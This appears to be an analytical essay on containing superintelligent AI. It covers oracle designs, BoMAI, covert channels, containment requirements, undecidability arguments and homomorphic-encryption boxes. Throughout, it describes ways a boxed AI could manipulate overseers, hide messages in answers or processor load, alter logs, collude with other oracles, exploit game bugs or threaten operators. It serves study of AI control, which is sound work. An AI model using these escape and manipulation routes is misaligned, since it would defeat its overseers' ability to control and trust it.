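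A boxed AI would find it far easier to get a chance to persuade people, because its overseers bring it important questions and read the answers closely. To influence the design of the next AI, it may only have to wait until they ask about it. The weak effect of passing remarks is more reassuring, because it suggests that an AI can't easily change overseers' minds by slipping a sentence into an answer about something else. But it may not need to change their minds if it can get its way by choosing which of several correct answers to give them.

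Velez and colleagues also found that people who used the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased, by about 0.12 points on a five-point scale, and were less willing to keep using it. Researchers can detect such a small difference in perceived bias by averaging over two thousand people, but a team of five overseers could not notice it.

### Does a warning help?

Overseers would know that the AI might try to manipulate them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short notice saying that AI systems can have motives to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the notice cut the change in participants' political opinions by 48%. Telling participants which side the AI would argue for as well made no clear further difference.

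That is an impressive result for a few sentences of text, but about half of the effect remained. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested a warning in another setting, conversations in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories they believed. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not substantially weaken its effect, and neither did presenting the exchange as a debate. Of the changes tested, only forbidding the AI to use facts and evidence substantially weakened the effect.

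The two results may well be compatible. There are respectable arguments on both sides of most political questions, so it makes sense to discount a one-sided case once you know it is one-sided. But many popular conspiracy theories are false, and good evidence against them is still good when it comes from someone who wants to persuade you. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs.

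Overseers consult the AI for its evidence, so they can't discount everything it tells them. A warning will help them most if they can tell when the AI has left out relevant evidence.

### From volunteers to overseers

Overseers would have several advantages over the people in these experiments. Most participants had little reason to defend their opinion of a housing policy or a basic income. A gatekeeper has a rule to follow and knows that breaking it could be catastrophic, so a 13-point change in average opinion does not mean that 13% of gatekeepers would open the box. Yudkowsky's two defeats at higher stakes are weak evidence that people are harder to persuade when they have more to lose. However, a real AI could offer real benefits, which a role-player cannot.

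Training probably helps a little. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew a lot about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Consulting colleagues should help more, unless the AI has influenced them all in the same way. There is very little evidence about this, because the persuasion experiments tested people one at a time and the standard AI-box rules forbid the gatekeeper from talking to friends. Yudkowsky suggested that others try the test with a committee of gatekeepers.

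Persuasion fades over months, which strengthens the case for making overseers wait, with the channel closed, before any major decision. Overseers who consult the AI every day would keep renewing the effect and might come to trust it more than participants trusted a stranger after 14 minutes.

An AI that works with the same few people for months could also study them. Present systems seem to gain little from this. Argyle et al. (2025) found that neither tailoring a message to the recipient nor holding a conversation was much more persuasive than sending a single generic message. Tuxedage, a human player, knew one gatekeeper personally and built a strategy around that person's character, but misjudged it. These persuaders had limited ability and information, and a superintelligence might find weaknesses that they missed. This difference therefore favours the AI, but nobody has measured by how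 much.

It is also uncertain whether a superintelligent AI's greater general ability would make it more persuasive. The best reason to expect a ceiling is that the AI lost its whole advantage over coached debaters when it had to write at their pace, even though it knew far more than any of them. Perhaps there is a limit to how much anyone can change a stranger's opinions in a few short messages. But the systems in that experiment were far from superintelligent, and they were trying to win an argument about public policy, with no plan beyond the conversation.

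## Can an AI be built to gain nothing by influencing its overseers?

A superintelligence would have no reason to manipulate its overseers, however persuasive it became, if their reactions could not affect anything it wanted. Several researchers have tried to design an AI that meets this condition. If one of these designs worked, it would matter much less how easily people can be persuaded.

### Resets, discounting, virtual worlds and indifference

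One simple method that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discuss in their 2012 paper on oracles is to reset the oracle after every answer. This wipes its memory but leaves its goal unchanged. If the oracle wants more computer factories, every fresh copy will too, and each can recommend the battery design that requires those factories without knowing what earlier copies recommended. An oracle that wants to keep its memory also has a reason to talk its overseers out of the reset.

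Steep discounting makes an AI give far more weight to near-term rewards than to later ones. If a reward loses half its value with every hour of delay, a reward a day away is worth about a seventeen-millionth of one received now, and a plan whose rewards are years away is worth almost nothing. But even that tiny value can decide between two answers that are equally good in the short run. Discounting also gives no protection against quick schemes, and it works badly for hard questions. If overseers need a month to find out whether an answer was right, their verdict will have little effect on the oracle's answers.

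The builders could instead run the AI in a virtual world and give it goals that concern only that world. An AI that wanted only to fill a simulated blackboard with proofs would have no direct interest in real people. But the simulation runs on a real computer, and real people decide how long to keep it running. An AI that worked this out could get more of what it wanted by influencing them. To stop it from working this out, the builders would have to hide all evidence of themselves, which Chalmers doubted anyone could do.

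Calculated indifference is a method in which the builders adjust the AI's rewards so that it expects to do equally well whether or not some event happens, such as people reading its answer. Suppose an honest answer is worth 6 to the AI if nobody reads it and 10 if somebody does, while a manipulative answer is worth 5 unread and 50 read. The builders subtract 4 from the value of the honest answer when it is read and 45 from that of the manipulative one. The honest answer is now worth 6 and the manipulative one 5, whether or not anyone reads it, so the AI gives the honest answer.

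The adjustment has to be right for every answer the AI might consider. It is also unclear why an unread answer should be worth anything to the AI, since people can't reward the AI for a correct answer they never see.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, get around this by having a machine score the unread answers. They assume the worst about the oracle's abilities: at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it, and release would bring it the greatest possible reward. An ordinary reward-seeking oracle would give that answer. The counterfactual oracle works as follows:

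1. The overseers ask for the future value of some measurable quantity *F*, and the oracle gives an answer *o*.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer.
3. If the draw does not hide it, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If the draw does hide it, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits until the true value of *F* is known and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

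The reward is *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the oracle its highest expected score when it reports the value it expects.

Suppose a government asks an oracle to forecast next spring's wheat price, and there is a 1% chance that the forecast will be hidden from everyone. The oracle thinks that if nobody reads the forecast, the price has a 60% chance of being $200 a tonne and a 40% chance of being $300, for an average of $240. Suppose also that publishing a forecast of $300 would start a panic that drives the price to exactly $300. The oracle's score is 10,000 minus the square of its error.

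| Forecast | Expected score if hidden | Expected reward with a 1% chance of hiding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 | 6,000 | 60 |
| $240 | 7,600 | 76 |
| $250 | 7,500 | 75 |
| $300 | 4,000 | 40 |

An oracle scored on published forecasts would do best by forecasting $300, because the panic would make the forecast perfect and earn the oracle all 10,000 points. The counterfactual oracle earns nothing from the panic and does best by forecasting $240. The government can read that forecast 99 times out of 100.

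The oracle must not know the result of the draw before it answers. Any answer that people read earns it zero, so if it knew that its answer would be read, it would have no reason to prefer a true one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the scheme on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, publishing a forecast of 6 produced a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its errors on those fell to zero. Its published forecasts stayed wrong, as expected. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true if published (4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5), but the network had no incentive to find it. The network was far too simple to manipulate anyone deliberately, so the experiment illustrates the incentive but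 doesn't test how a cleverer system would respond to it.

The design suits questions about what will happen if nobody acts on the answer. Warnings are probably the best use. If an oracle forecasts that a dam will fail and engineers then repair it, the forecast turns out to be false but has still been useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about predictions of risk, and proposes a variant in which the answer is hidden only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning. The answers can also be long, since the oracle has no reason to put anything harmful in them, and one hidden episode can cover many questions.

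The restrictions are still severe. If overseers ask whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to test it even when the forecast is hidden. If each answer has a 1% chance of being hidden, the overseers would need to ask roughly 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. They must also never learn the hidden answers. If they ask a second oracle the same question, the first may predict this, and it will then forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

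### The low-bandwidth oracle

People often want an answer that will still be right after they act on it. For these cases, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a low-bandwidth oracle. People read every answer, but the oracle can choose only from a short list that the overseers drew up beforehand and believe to be safe. Its reward depends only on the current question and arrives before the episode ends, so the oracle gains nothing by spreading a plan over several answers.

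Suppose the overseers list five companies and ask the oracle which one's shares will do best over the next week. A week later, a simple formula can set the oracle's reward at (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of companies and *r* is the rank of the one it named. The best performer earns 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0.

This oracle can still gain by influencing people. If investors rush to buy whatever it names, it gains most by naming the company whose shares they can most easily push to the top. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer does not change when people read the oracle's answer. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

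They also suggest using the oracle for harder questions, such as which of many research projects to fund. The overseers fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The judgement of how well each project did can be entirely subjective. This greatly widens the range of questions the oracle can be asked, but also gives it a reason to choose projects that will impress the judges.

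Splitting a long answer between two oracles is risky. Suppose the overseers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe. Each oracle can then choose among 32 messages, but together they can produce 1,024 combinations, some of which may be dangerous even though neither half is. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow splitting an answer only if the overseers can check the first half and reward the first oracle before they start the second.

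### An operator in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) allow a much freer conversation with their design, boxed myopic artificial intelligence (BoMAI). A human operator sits in a sealed room with the computer, exchanges text with the AI and rewards it with numbers between 0 and 1. "Myopic" means that the AI tries to maximise only its reward from the current episode. The operator can press a button to leave, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and the AI gets no reward for the remaining steps.

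The AI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then the episode is over and the operator has already given the AI all its rewards. An AI that cares only about those rewards therefore gains nothing from power outside the room, even if it knows exactly how to get it.

This works only if no information leaves the room during an episode. Cohen and colleagues describe a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a Faraday cage around the outside. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room. They consider the operator's job much safer than coal mining. They also discuss whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, and point out that a human body stops only about one every few years.

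Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the argument so far. The rewards are numbers in a computer's memory, and somebody could change them later. The AI might wonder whether it could trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that would eventually overwrite them. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the AI's experience fits two beliefs equally well: its reward is the number the operator enters, or its reward is the number the memory ends up holding. An AI with the second belief has a reason to influence the outside world.

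Cohen and colleagues deal with this by having the AI give less starting weight to models of the world that need more memory to predict the events of an episode. If the operator's number is final, a model can leave the outside world unchanged until the door opens. A model in which later tampering counts must compute, during the episode, what the operator will do afterwards, which should take more memory. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's starting weight by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.01, a model that needs five extra units starts with a ten-billionth of the weight. Experience can't make up the difference if both models predict it equally well.

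Their safety theorem concerns what they call benign models, in which the AI's actions can't affect its current rewards through the outside world. For any probability below 1, there is a β small enough that, with at least that probability, the AI always plans with benign models from some point on. They also prove that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less as it learns.

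These results need two main assumptions. One is that the models the AI considers include the true description of the world. This requires the AI to consider an enormous range of models, including one of the entire world, which no real computer could do. BoMAI is therefore a mathematical object to learn from, and Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable".

The other assumption is that a sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign always needs more memory than the true model. This is plausible, because modelling the room and its surroundings should take more memory than modelling the room alone. But a rough model of the room might save enough memory to fit in a model of the outside, so the assumption covers only very accurate models. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at neural networks that performed well on ten simulated control tasks. A pendulum described by three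 numbers needed a network layer only 8 units wide, while two versions of a walking robot described by 24 numbers needed layers of 400 and 1,600 units. This supports the idea that larger systems take more memory to model. It is much weaker evidence about which beliefs an advanced AI would form about its own reward, and Cohen and colleagues do not claim to have settled the matter.

The theorem also gives no date by which the AI becomes safe, and one disaster before then could make its later safety irrelevant. Cohen and colleagues answer informally that the AI would soon learn that it earns nothing after the door opens, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. That seems reasonable for an AI that starts with no knowledge, but it is less reassuring for one that has read much of the internet before it enters the room.

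BoMAI still has a strong incentive to influence the operator inside the room, who decides its reward. It will try to give convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can spot errors. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because people can discover a faulty answer, learn from it and try again. They are right that an AI with no goals outside the room has no reason to make its errors harmful, but people could still die if a bridge were built from a convincing but faulty design.

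The AI might also threaten to cause harm in the outside world unless the operator gave it a high reward. The operator could defeat this threat by taking no action in the outside world based on the conversation, but would then lose the benefit of the AI's useful answers from that episode.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes two variants meant to produce correct answers. In one, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question inside the room, and both lose if the door opens early. The other rewards the AI for helping the operator predict real events. At the end of an episode, the operator states how probable some event is, and the AI does well if the operator gave a high probability to what happens. An AI that misled the operator would usually do worse.

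### What the box does and what the goal does

All three designs use a box, but none relies on the box alone:

| Design | What the box has to do | What the AI has to want |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual oracle | Keep hidden answers from everyone, and shut the oracle down before people read the others | A good score on hidden answers |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Block every answer that is not on the list | Reward for the current question |
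| BoMAI | Let nothing out of the room until the episode ends | Reward in the current episode |

An AI with long-term goals in BoMAI's room could use the operator as a messenger as soon as the door opened. The myopic AI would also be dangerous without the room, because it might find a way to use the outside world to raise its reward before the episode ended. The builders therefore have to solve motivation selection, which boxing had seemed to let them avoid. This is much easier than specifying everything people value, since "maximise this score" is a short instruction, but they still have to produce an AI that has that goal and no other.

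### Does training produce the intended goal?

Training selects for behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, consider an oracle that learns to forecast from historical data. Training could produce an oracle that ignores the effects of its own forecasts, or one that takes those effects into account and looks for self-fulfilling forecasts. The oracle's forecasts had no effect on the outcomes in the historical data, so the two perform identically until people begin to use their forecasts.

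Training only on hidden answers should help, because it rewards the oracle for forecasting as though nobody will read its answers. Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle might still know and care about the real world. Similarly, a person who answers a question about a fight between Harry Potter and Superman is describing a fictional world, but may choose the answer to impress real friends. Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that many training methods produce myopic oracles by default, but they know of no way to make this more likely.

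If answers are rarely hidden, even a slight interest in the real world could be enough to make the oracle lie. In the wheat example, the honest forecast beats the one that causes a panic by only 36 points of expected reward. If the oracle had some other goal that a panic would serve, it would benefit in the 99% of cases where people read the forecast, so a benefit worth 37 points would be enough to make it lie. If half the forecasts were hidden, the benefit would have to exceed 3,600 points. Overseers can therefore make honesty more robust by hiding more answers, but then they have fewer to use.

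Armstrong (2019) argues in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that the counterfactual approach can also work with a system that predicts the next item in a sequence and has no reward to maximise. This might avoid some of the problems with goals, but the predictor still has to learn to predict the right thing.

Myopia may also be fragile. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) studies systems that could do better by changing the data they will face later, which their designers do not want them to do. Ordinary training adjusts a network to do better on the current question, so it does not obviously reward such behaviour. But developers may also train many versions and keep whichever does best over several months. They would then favour a version that made later questions easier, even if they had rewarded it only for its answer to the current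 question.

### Cooperation between oracles

A design that would be safe with one oracle may fail with two. Armstrong himself raised this problem in *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*. Acausal trade is cooperation without communication, in which each party does its share because it expects a similar reasoner to do the same. Many low-bandwidth oracles could each contribute a fragment of a dangerous program. With counterfactual oracles, two would be enough. Each could use the last digits of its answer, with very little loss of accuracy, to hide the design of an AI that would give the other oracle the maximum reward.

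The scheme can work because the draws are independent. If each oracle has a 1% chance of having its answer hidden, then when the first oracle's answer is hidden, there is a 99% chance that people will read the second's. The first oracle can therefore receive help in the only cases that count toward its reward. Whether real oracles would cooperate depends on how they make decisions, and Armstrong does not claim that they automatically would.

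Oracles could also interfere with each other without any such bargain. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own forecast but that people will read the other's. The only stable result is a pair of forecasts that make each other true, the outcome the design was meant to prevent. One project could use a single draw to hide all its oracles' answers, but rival companies would have to agree to share a draw and to leave the same questions unanswered whenever the draw hid the answers.

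### What a machine can score

*Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* describes the design as separating training episodes, in which only a secure automatic system sees the output, from use episodes, in which people read it but the oracle learns nothing. This protects people from a reward-seeking oracle, but it gives the oracle a reason to look for weaknesses in the scoring system instead. Armstrong and O'Rourke explicitly assume that the oracle can't manipulate that system.

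The assumption is most believable when scoring is simple. A program that subtracts a forecast from the actual wheat price gives an oracle very little to exploit. Mathematical proofs are better still because they can be checked without waiting for events. Scoring a prediction about a drug whose effects take twenty years to appear would require a scoring system that stayed secure for that long, and the oracle would learn nothing from the result until then. No simple formula can score an economic policy or a design for the next AI, so the overseers would have to use human judges or another AI. The oracle would then gain by persuading the judge.

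## Can anyone prove that a box will hold?

An oracle that gains nothing by influencing people still needs a box that works as described. A hidden forecast has to stay hidden, and nothing may leave BoMAI's room until the episode ends. Engineers can test a box by attacking it, but a superintelligence might find an attack they missed, so a proof would be more reassuring than successful tests. Computer scientists began studying this question in the 1970s for more ordinary untrustworthy programs.

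### Channels that nobody designed

Butler Lampson's confinement problem is how to stop a program from leaking a customer's private data, for instance to the program's owner. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the bad results as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

Lampson (1973) collected examples of such leaks in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. The program could save the data in a file for the program's owner to pick up later. It could encode a few bits in the bill, for example by charging $10.37 instead of $10.38. Some systems don't let anyone write to a file while a program is reading it, so the program could open a file to send a 1 and close it to send a 0. The owner would read the message by repeatedly trying to write to the same file.

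A covert channel can carry a message through a very faint effect, such as a slight change in how busy the computer is. Lampson noted that a suitable code will get the message through reliably as long as the effect is not zero. Suppose an observer reads each signal correctly only 51% of the time. The channel then has a capacity of about 0.0003 bits per signal, or one reliable bit for every 3,500 signals. At a thousand signals a second, that is about 3,100 bytes a day, roughly the length of a 500-word answer.

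Total isolation would stop every leak, but Lampson called it impractical, and Chalmers later said much the same about AI. A more practical option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. Lampson also proposed letting the customer determine everything that goes into a channel. This works for a bill, because the customer can calculate the correct charge from a published price list and refuse to pay anything else. It works for an oracle's answer only if people can work out the answer themselves or check it.

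Lampson's program has an owner outside who knows how its message is encoded and is waiting for it. A boxed AI would have no such partner, so it would have to find someone or something that noticed its signal and responded usefully. But its builders would have to find every channel, and Lampson doubted there was any rigorous way to do this in even a moderately complex system.

### What a container has to guarantee

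Stopping leaks is only part of the job if people want to learn anything from the AI. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy set out six requirements in *The AGI Containment Problem*:

- Developers know everything the AI interacts with, including such things as radio interference and deleted files left on a disk.
- Logs and debugging tools show the computation that really took place.
- Tripwires work, and the AI can neither remove them nor study them in detail.
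- Developers can rerun a test on the same inputs and get the same result.
- After a test, they can restore the hardware completely, including its firmware, the built-in software that controls each device.
- Tests that run at the same time can't exchange information.

The requirement about logs is very important for monitored containment. If an AI can alter its own logs, its overseers may mistake messages from the AI for measurements. Disconnecting the computer from every network (an "air gap") does not prevent this.

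The AI could break these rules even if it did not want freedom. *The AGI Containment Problem* imagines an AI that wants only a high score in *Super Mario Bros.* Human players have found bugs in Mario games that let them run their own code, and the AI could use such a bug to write the largest possible number into the score. If the computer running the game can store larger numbers, the AI would have a reason to break into that too. It might then discover the internet, and other copies of Mario with low scores. A developer might want to run the AI first to test whether it is capable of this, but the test could itself be unsafe.

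In 2016, when the paper appeared, no available software met all six requirements. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, report that a critical security flaw had been discovered in the previous two years in every major sandboxing and virtual-machine product they examined. They recommend using several layers of different kinds, with alarms that go off when an AI gets through one of them. They see containment as a way to test AI systems safely while developers work on better goals for them, and agree with the critics that it is not a long-term solution.

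### A program that no checker can judge

Some critics say containment is impossible even in principle. Alfonseca and colleagues argue for this in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* using the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program and input.

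The proof is by contradiction. If such an algorithm *H* existed, a programmer could use it to write a program *P* that takes the text of any program and runs *H* to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text. *P* then runs forever if *H* outputs "stops" and stops if *H* outputs "runs forever". When *P* is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever *H* outputs about it, so *H* is wrong about *P* and can't exist.

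Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about harm:

1. Choose any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* stops, carries out some harmful act.
3. Running *T* harms nobody, so the new program does harm exactly when *T* stops.
4. A perfect harm-checker, applied to the new program, would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. No algorithm can do that in every case, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

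For example, *T* might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and the harmful act might be launching a missile. The checker can then approve the program only if no such number exists. To decide whether this short program is safe, it would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

The theorem covers all possible programs, but a builder has only one AI to check. Alfonseca and colleagues address this by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. The AI can then behave like any program, depending on its input, so no checker can be right about it for every input.

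The proof is sound, but it doesn't depend on the AI being intelligent. A similar argument shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever print the letter Q. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that billions of programs run without any guarantee and that people are confident in them for practical purposes. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, because learning systems are harder to predict. Their doubt is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't support it.

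### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, always finishes and is always right. Overseers can do without at least one of these properties.

Operators could use a monitor that blocks any program it can't verify as harmless. If its approvals are sound, it never lets a harmful program through, though it will also block some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment so that harmless programs must be allowed to run, so a monitor that blocks some of them fails by definition, even if everyone is safe. The AI also becomes less useful as the monitor blocks more harmless programs, and a monitor that can verify little of what a superintelligence does would block almost everything.

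The overseers could instead limit the running time. No algorithm can always tell whether a program will ever stop, but anyone can find out whether it stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A machine with *n* bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, so it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. This rarely helps in practice, because even 1,000 bits allow about 10³⁰¹ states. Very small programs can also run for an extremely long time before stopping. A Turing machine with six working states, which Pavel Kropitz found in 2010, takes more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. A time limit cuts such programs off, along with any useful answer that needed longer. It also can't rule out harm that comes later, when people act on the output.

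A third choice is to admit only programs built to be checkable. Engineers already do this for safety-critical software such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a superintelligence fit to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change could not operate under such restrictions. They are probably right about the AI itself, but overseers could still apply the restrictions to programs the AI writes. For example, they could ask a boxed AI for a railway signalling program together with a proof that the program never sends two trains onto the same stretch of track. They could then check the proof mechanically and reject any program without a valid one. But they would lose the AI's help with every problem where nobody can write down exactly what a safe answer would be, which includes most of public policy.

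A box can work without anyone predicting harm, though all three replies accept that containment means predicting it. Lampson observed that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program when it runs, not a property of the program. A computer with no network connection keeps a program off the internet whether or not the program would have tried to get there. Alfonseca and colleagues explicitly assume that the AI has at least one operation available that harms humans. Physical containment tries to remove all such operations, and their theorem has no bearing on whether it succeeds.

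When an answer leaves the box, the overseers again need to predict its effects. If the answer is an arbitrary program, they can't rely on any general method to tell them whether running it would do harm. So although the theorem is a poor argument against boxing an AI, it is a good argument against running the AI's code merely because an automatic scanner has approved it.

### Yampolskiy's case against full control

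Roman Yampolskiy, who helped write the list of containment requirements, also argues that containment and every other kind of control will ultimately fail. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he concludes that people can at best hope for "safer" AI, and that this is not enough when a failure could mean extinction.

Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they put great effort into solving it, and Yampolskiy finds no proof or even rigorous argument that the control problem is solvable. This is a fair reason to ask for proof from a company that wants to build a superintelligence and assumes that it will be able to control it. The lack of a proof is not evidence that control is impossible, because there may be no proof of that either.

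Yampolskiy concentrates on the worst case, an AI that keeps improving itself, because a method that could control it would also control anything easier. But even if nobody can control such an AI, people may still be able to contain one that answers a single question and then shuts down. Yampolskiy agrees that a program that only plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable, so the limit of control lies somewhere between that program and the self-improving AI, and the worst-case argument does not show where.

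The claim that there is "no such thing as partial safety" with existential risks seems mistaken to me. A box that reduced the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 1% would not be safe, but it would still be very valuable. Yampolskiy is more convincing when he calls capability control a temporary measure at best, and supporters of boxing say roughly the same.

Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two meanings of "impossible": a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and "I can't see any way to do that." The undecidability theorem shows that perfect prediction is impossible in the first sense. The claim that no physical box can hold a superintelligence is, so far, a claim of impossibility in the second sense.

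### A box made of encryption

Paul Christiano's cryptographic box comes closer than any other proposal to a box that provably holds. It is meant to close the channels that worried Bostrom and Lampson, such as radio signals, heat and processor load.

The box needs fully homomorphic encryption. *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (Gentry, 2010) describes a scheme that can handle even very complex processing. A toy version with whole numbers shows how a worker without the key can compute on encrypted data. To encrypt a bit, the key holder picks a small number, odd for 1 and even for 0, and adds a random multiple of the secret key. If the key is 1,001, a 1 might become 7 + 52 × 1,001 = 52,059, and a 0 might become 10 + 37 × 1,001 = 37,047.

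The worker adds the two encrypted numbers and gets 89,106. The owner of the key divides this by 1,001 and finds a remainder of 17. Because 17 is odd, the answer is 1, which is correct for 1 + 0. Multiplication also works, since the product leaves a remainder of 7 × 10 = 70, which is even, and 1 × 0 is 0. A computer can build any program out of additions and multiplications of bits, so the worker can in principle run any program on encrypted data. But the remainders grow with every step, and decryption fails once they pass 1,001. Real schemes use enormous numbers and periodically refresh the encrypted data, which takes a lot of computation.

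Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, applies this to an untrusted AI. The builders encrypt the AI and everything they want it to study, and keep the key well away from the computer that runs the AI. The AI writes an encrypted answer. The builders then destroy the AI, run an encrypted checking program on the answer, and decrypt a single bit that shows whether the answer passed. If it failed, they decrypt nothing else. Christiano's main example of an answer is the code of a new AI that the checking program can certify as friendly to humans. The builders would also run this new AI encrypted and decrypt only its output.

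The security argument relies on good encryption, which prevents anyone without the key from telling the encrypted AI apart from an encrypted harmless program of the same size in any feasible amount of time. If the AI could affect the outside world in some detectable way just by running, an observer could use that effect to tell the two apart. So if the encryption is good, the AI has no such effect. It can't use its processor as a radio, because the host's circuits handle only scrambled numbers that look the same whatever the AI is computing. It also can't signal by finishing early, because the builders have to fix the number of steps in advance.

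None of this affects the content of the answer, which may still be a persuasive lie. Christiano therefore requires an automatic screen that leaves the AI too little freedom to do harm. This is feasible for a problem with one correct answer that a program can verify. If there are several correct answers, the AI can again choose the one it prefers. A follow-up post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, treats this as a separate problem, in which a hostile genie in a bottle can speak only through a filter its owner designed.

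Certifying a friendly AI is far harder than verifying one correct answer. In the comments on Christiano's post, Yudkowsky thought people were very unlikely to learn how to verify a friendly AI supplied by a hostile superintelligence before they could build one themselves. Christiano hoped that checking would be much easier than building, but agreed that the weak point was the friendliness test rather than the quarantine.

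The quarantine also makes computation extremely slow. *FHE can't save us*, a 2024 post on such boxes, puts the slowdown at between a thousand and a million times, so an hour's work would take between six weeks and 114 years. A millionfold slowdown would cancel the whole advantage of Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner. Those guarding the system might welcome that, but a developer in a race would not choose it. In a later comment on *AI safety bounty for practical homomorphic encryption*, Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would be hard to accept and had become sceptical that this kind of boxing was important. Companies would probably give AI systems wide access to the world long before anyone confined one so strictly.

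Someone also has to hold the key, and whoever does would decide whether to release a superintelligence. *FHE can't save us* suggests splitting the key among several countries or institutions so that a minimum number of them must agree, but the extra cryptography would make the computation perhaps another hundred times slower.

### Problems that may be easier than they look

The security argument rests on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard. Gentry's scheme uses lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers believe that someone who has only an awkward description of such a grid can't find the grid point nearest to a given position in a reasonable time. They believe this mainly because many capable people have tried to find a fast method and failed.

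If the problem really is hard, a superintelligence is as stuck as anyone else, but if it only looks hard, a superintelligence is the most likely party to find out. Results from 2026 make this a practical concern. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and to improve attacks on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

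Another set of results from Anthropic, unlike the December findings, does concern lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new attack on some structured lattices, whose regularities make encryption more efficient. The attack's running time grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* measures the size of the problem. Ignoring constants, if *n* is 1,024, then *n* to the power log₂ *n* is about 10³⁰, whereas 2ⁿ, which grows exponentially, is about 10³⁰⁸.

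The attack needs a large quantum computer, and its constants are so large that it is far slower than older attacks at the sizes used in current encryption standards. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the case for them. Homomorphic encryption can use unstructured lattices, though that makes it even slower. So nobody has broken Christiano's box, and part of the mathematics behind it looks more secure than before. But its builders would be relying on a mathematical problem being too hard for an AI that might be much better at mathematics than they are.

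A box could avoid that bet by using encryption with perfect secrecy, which holds however much computing power an attacker has. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a post from December 2023, proposes building such a box with Min Liang's method, which slows programs by at most a factor of three but runs only on quantum computers. The post sets out a plan for a proof that a computer can check line by line, but estimates that a superintelligence that wanted to get out would still have about a 95% chance of finding a flaw.

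This pessimism comes from a story from the Second World War. The American army and navy used a cipher machine, the 131-B2, whose method had a proof of perfect secrecy. In 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that an instrument elsewhere in the laboratory showed spikes whenever the machine was working. The machine was giving off radio waves, and the secret message could be read from the spikes. The proof was correct, but it covered only the mathematics of the cipher, not the electrical circuit that carried it out.

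### From a verified model to a real machine

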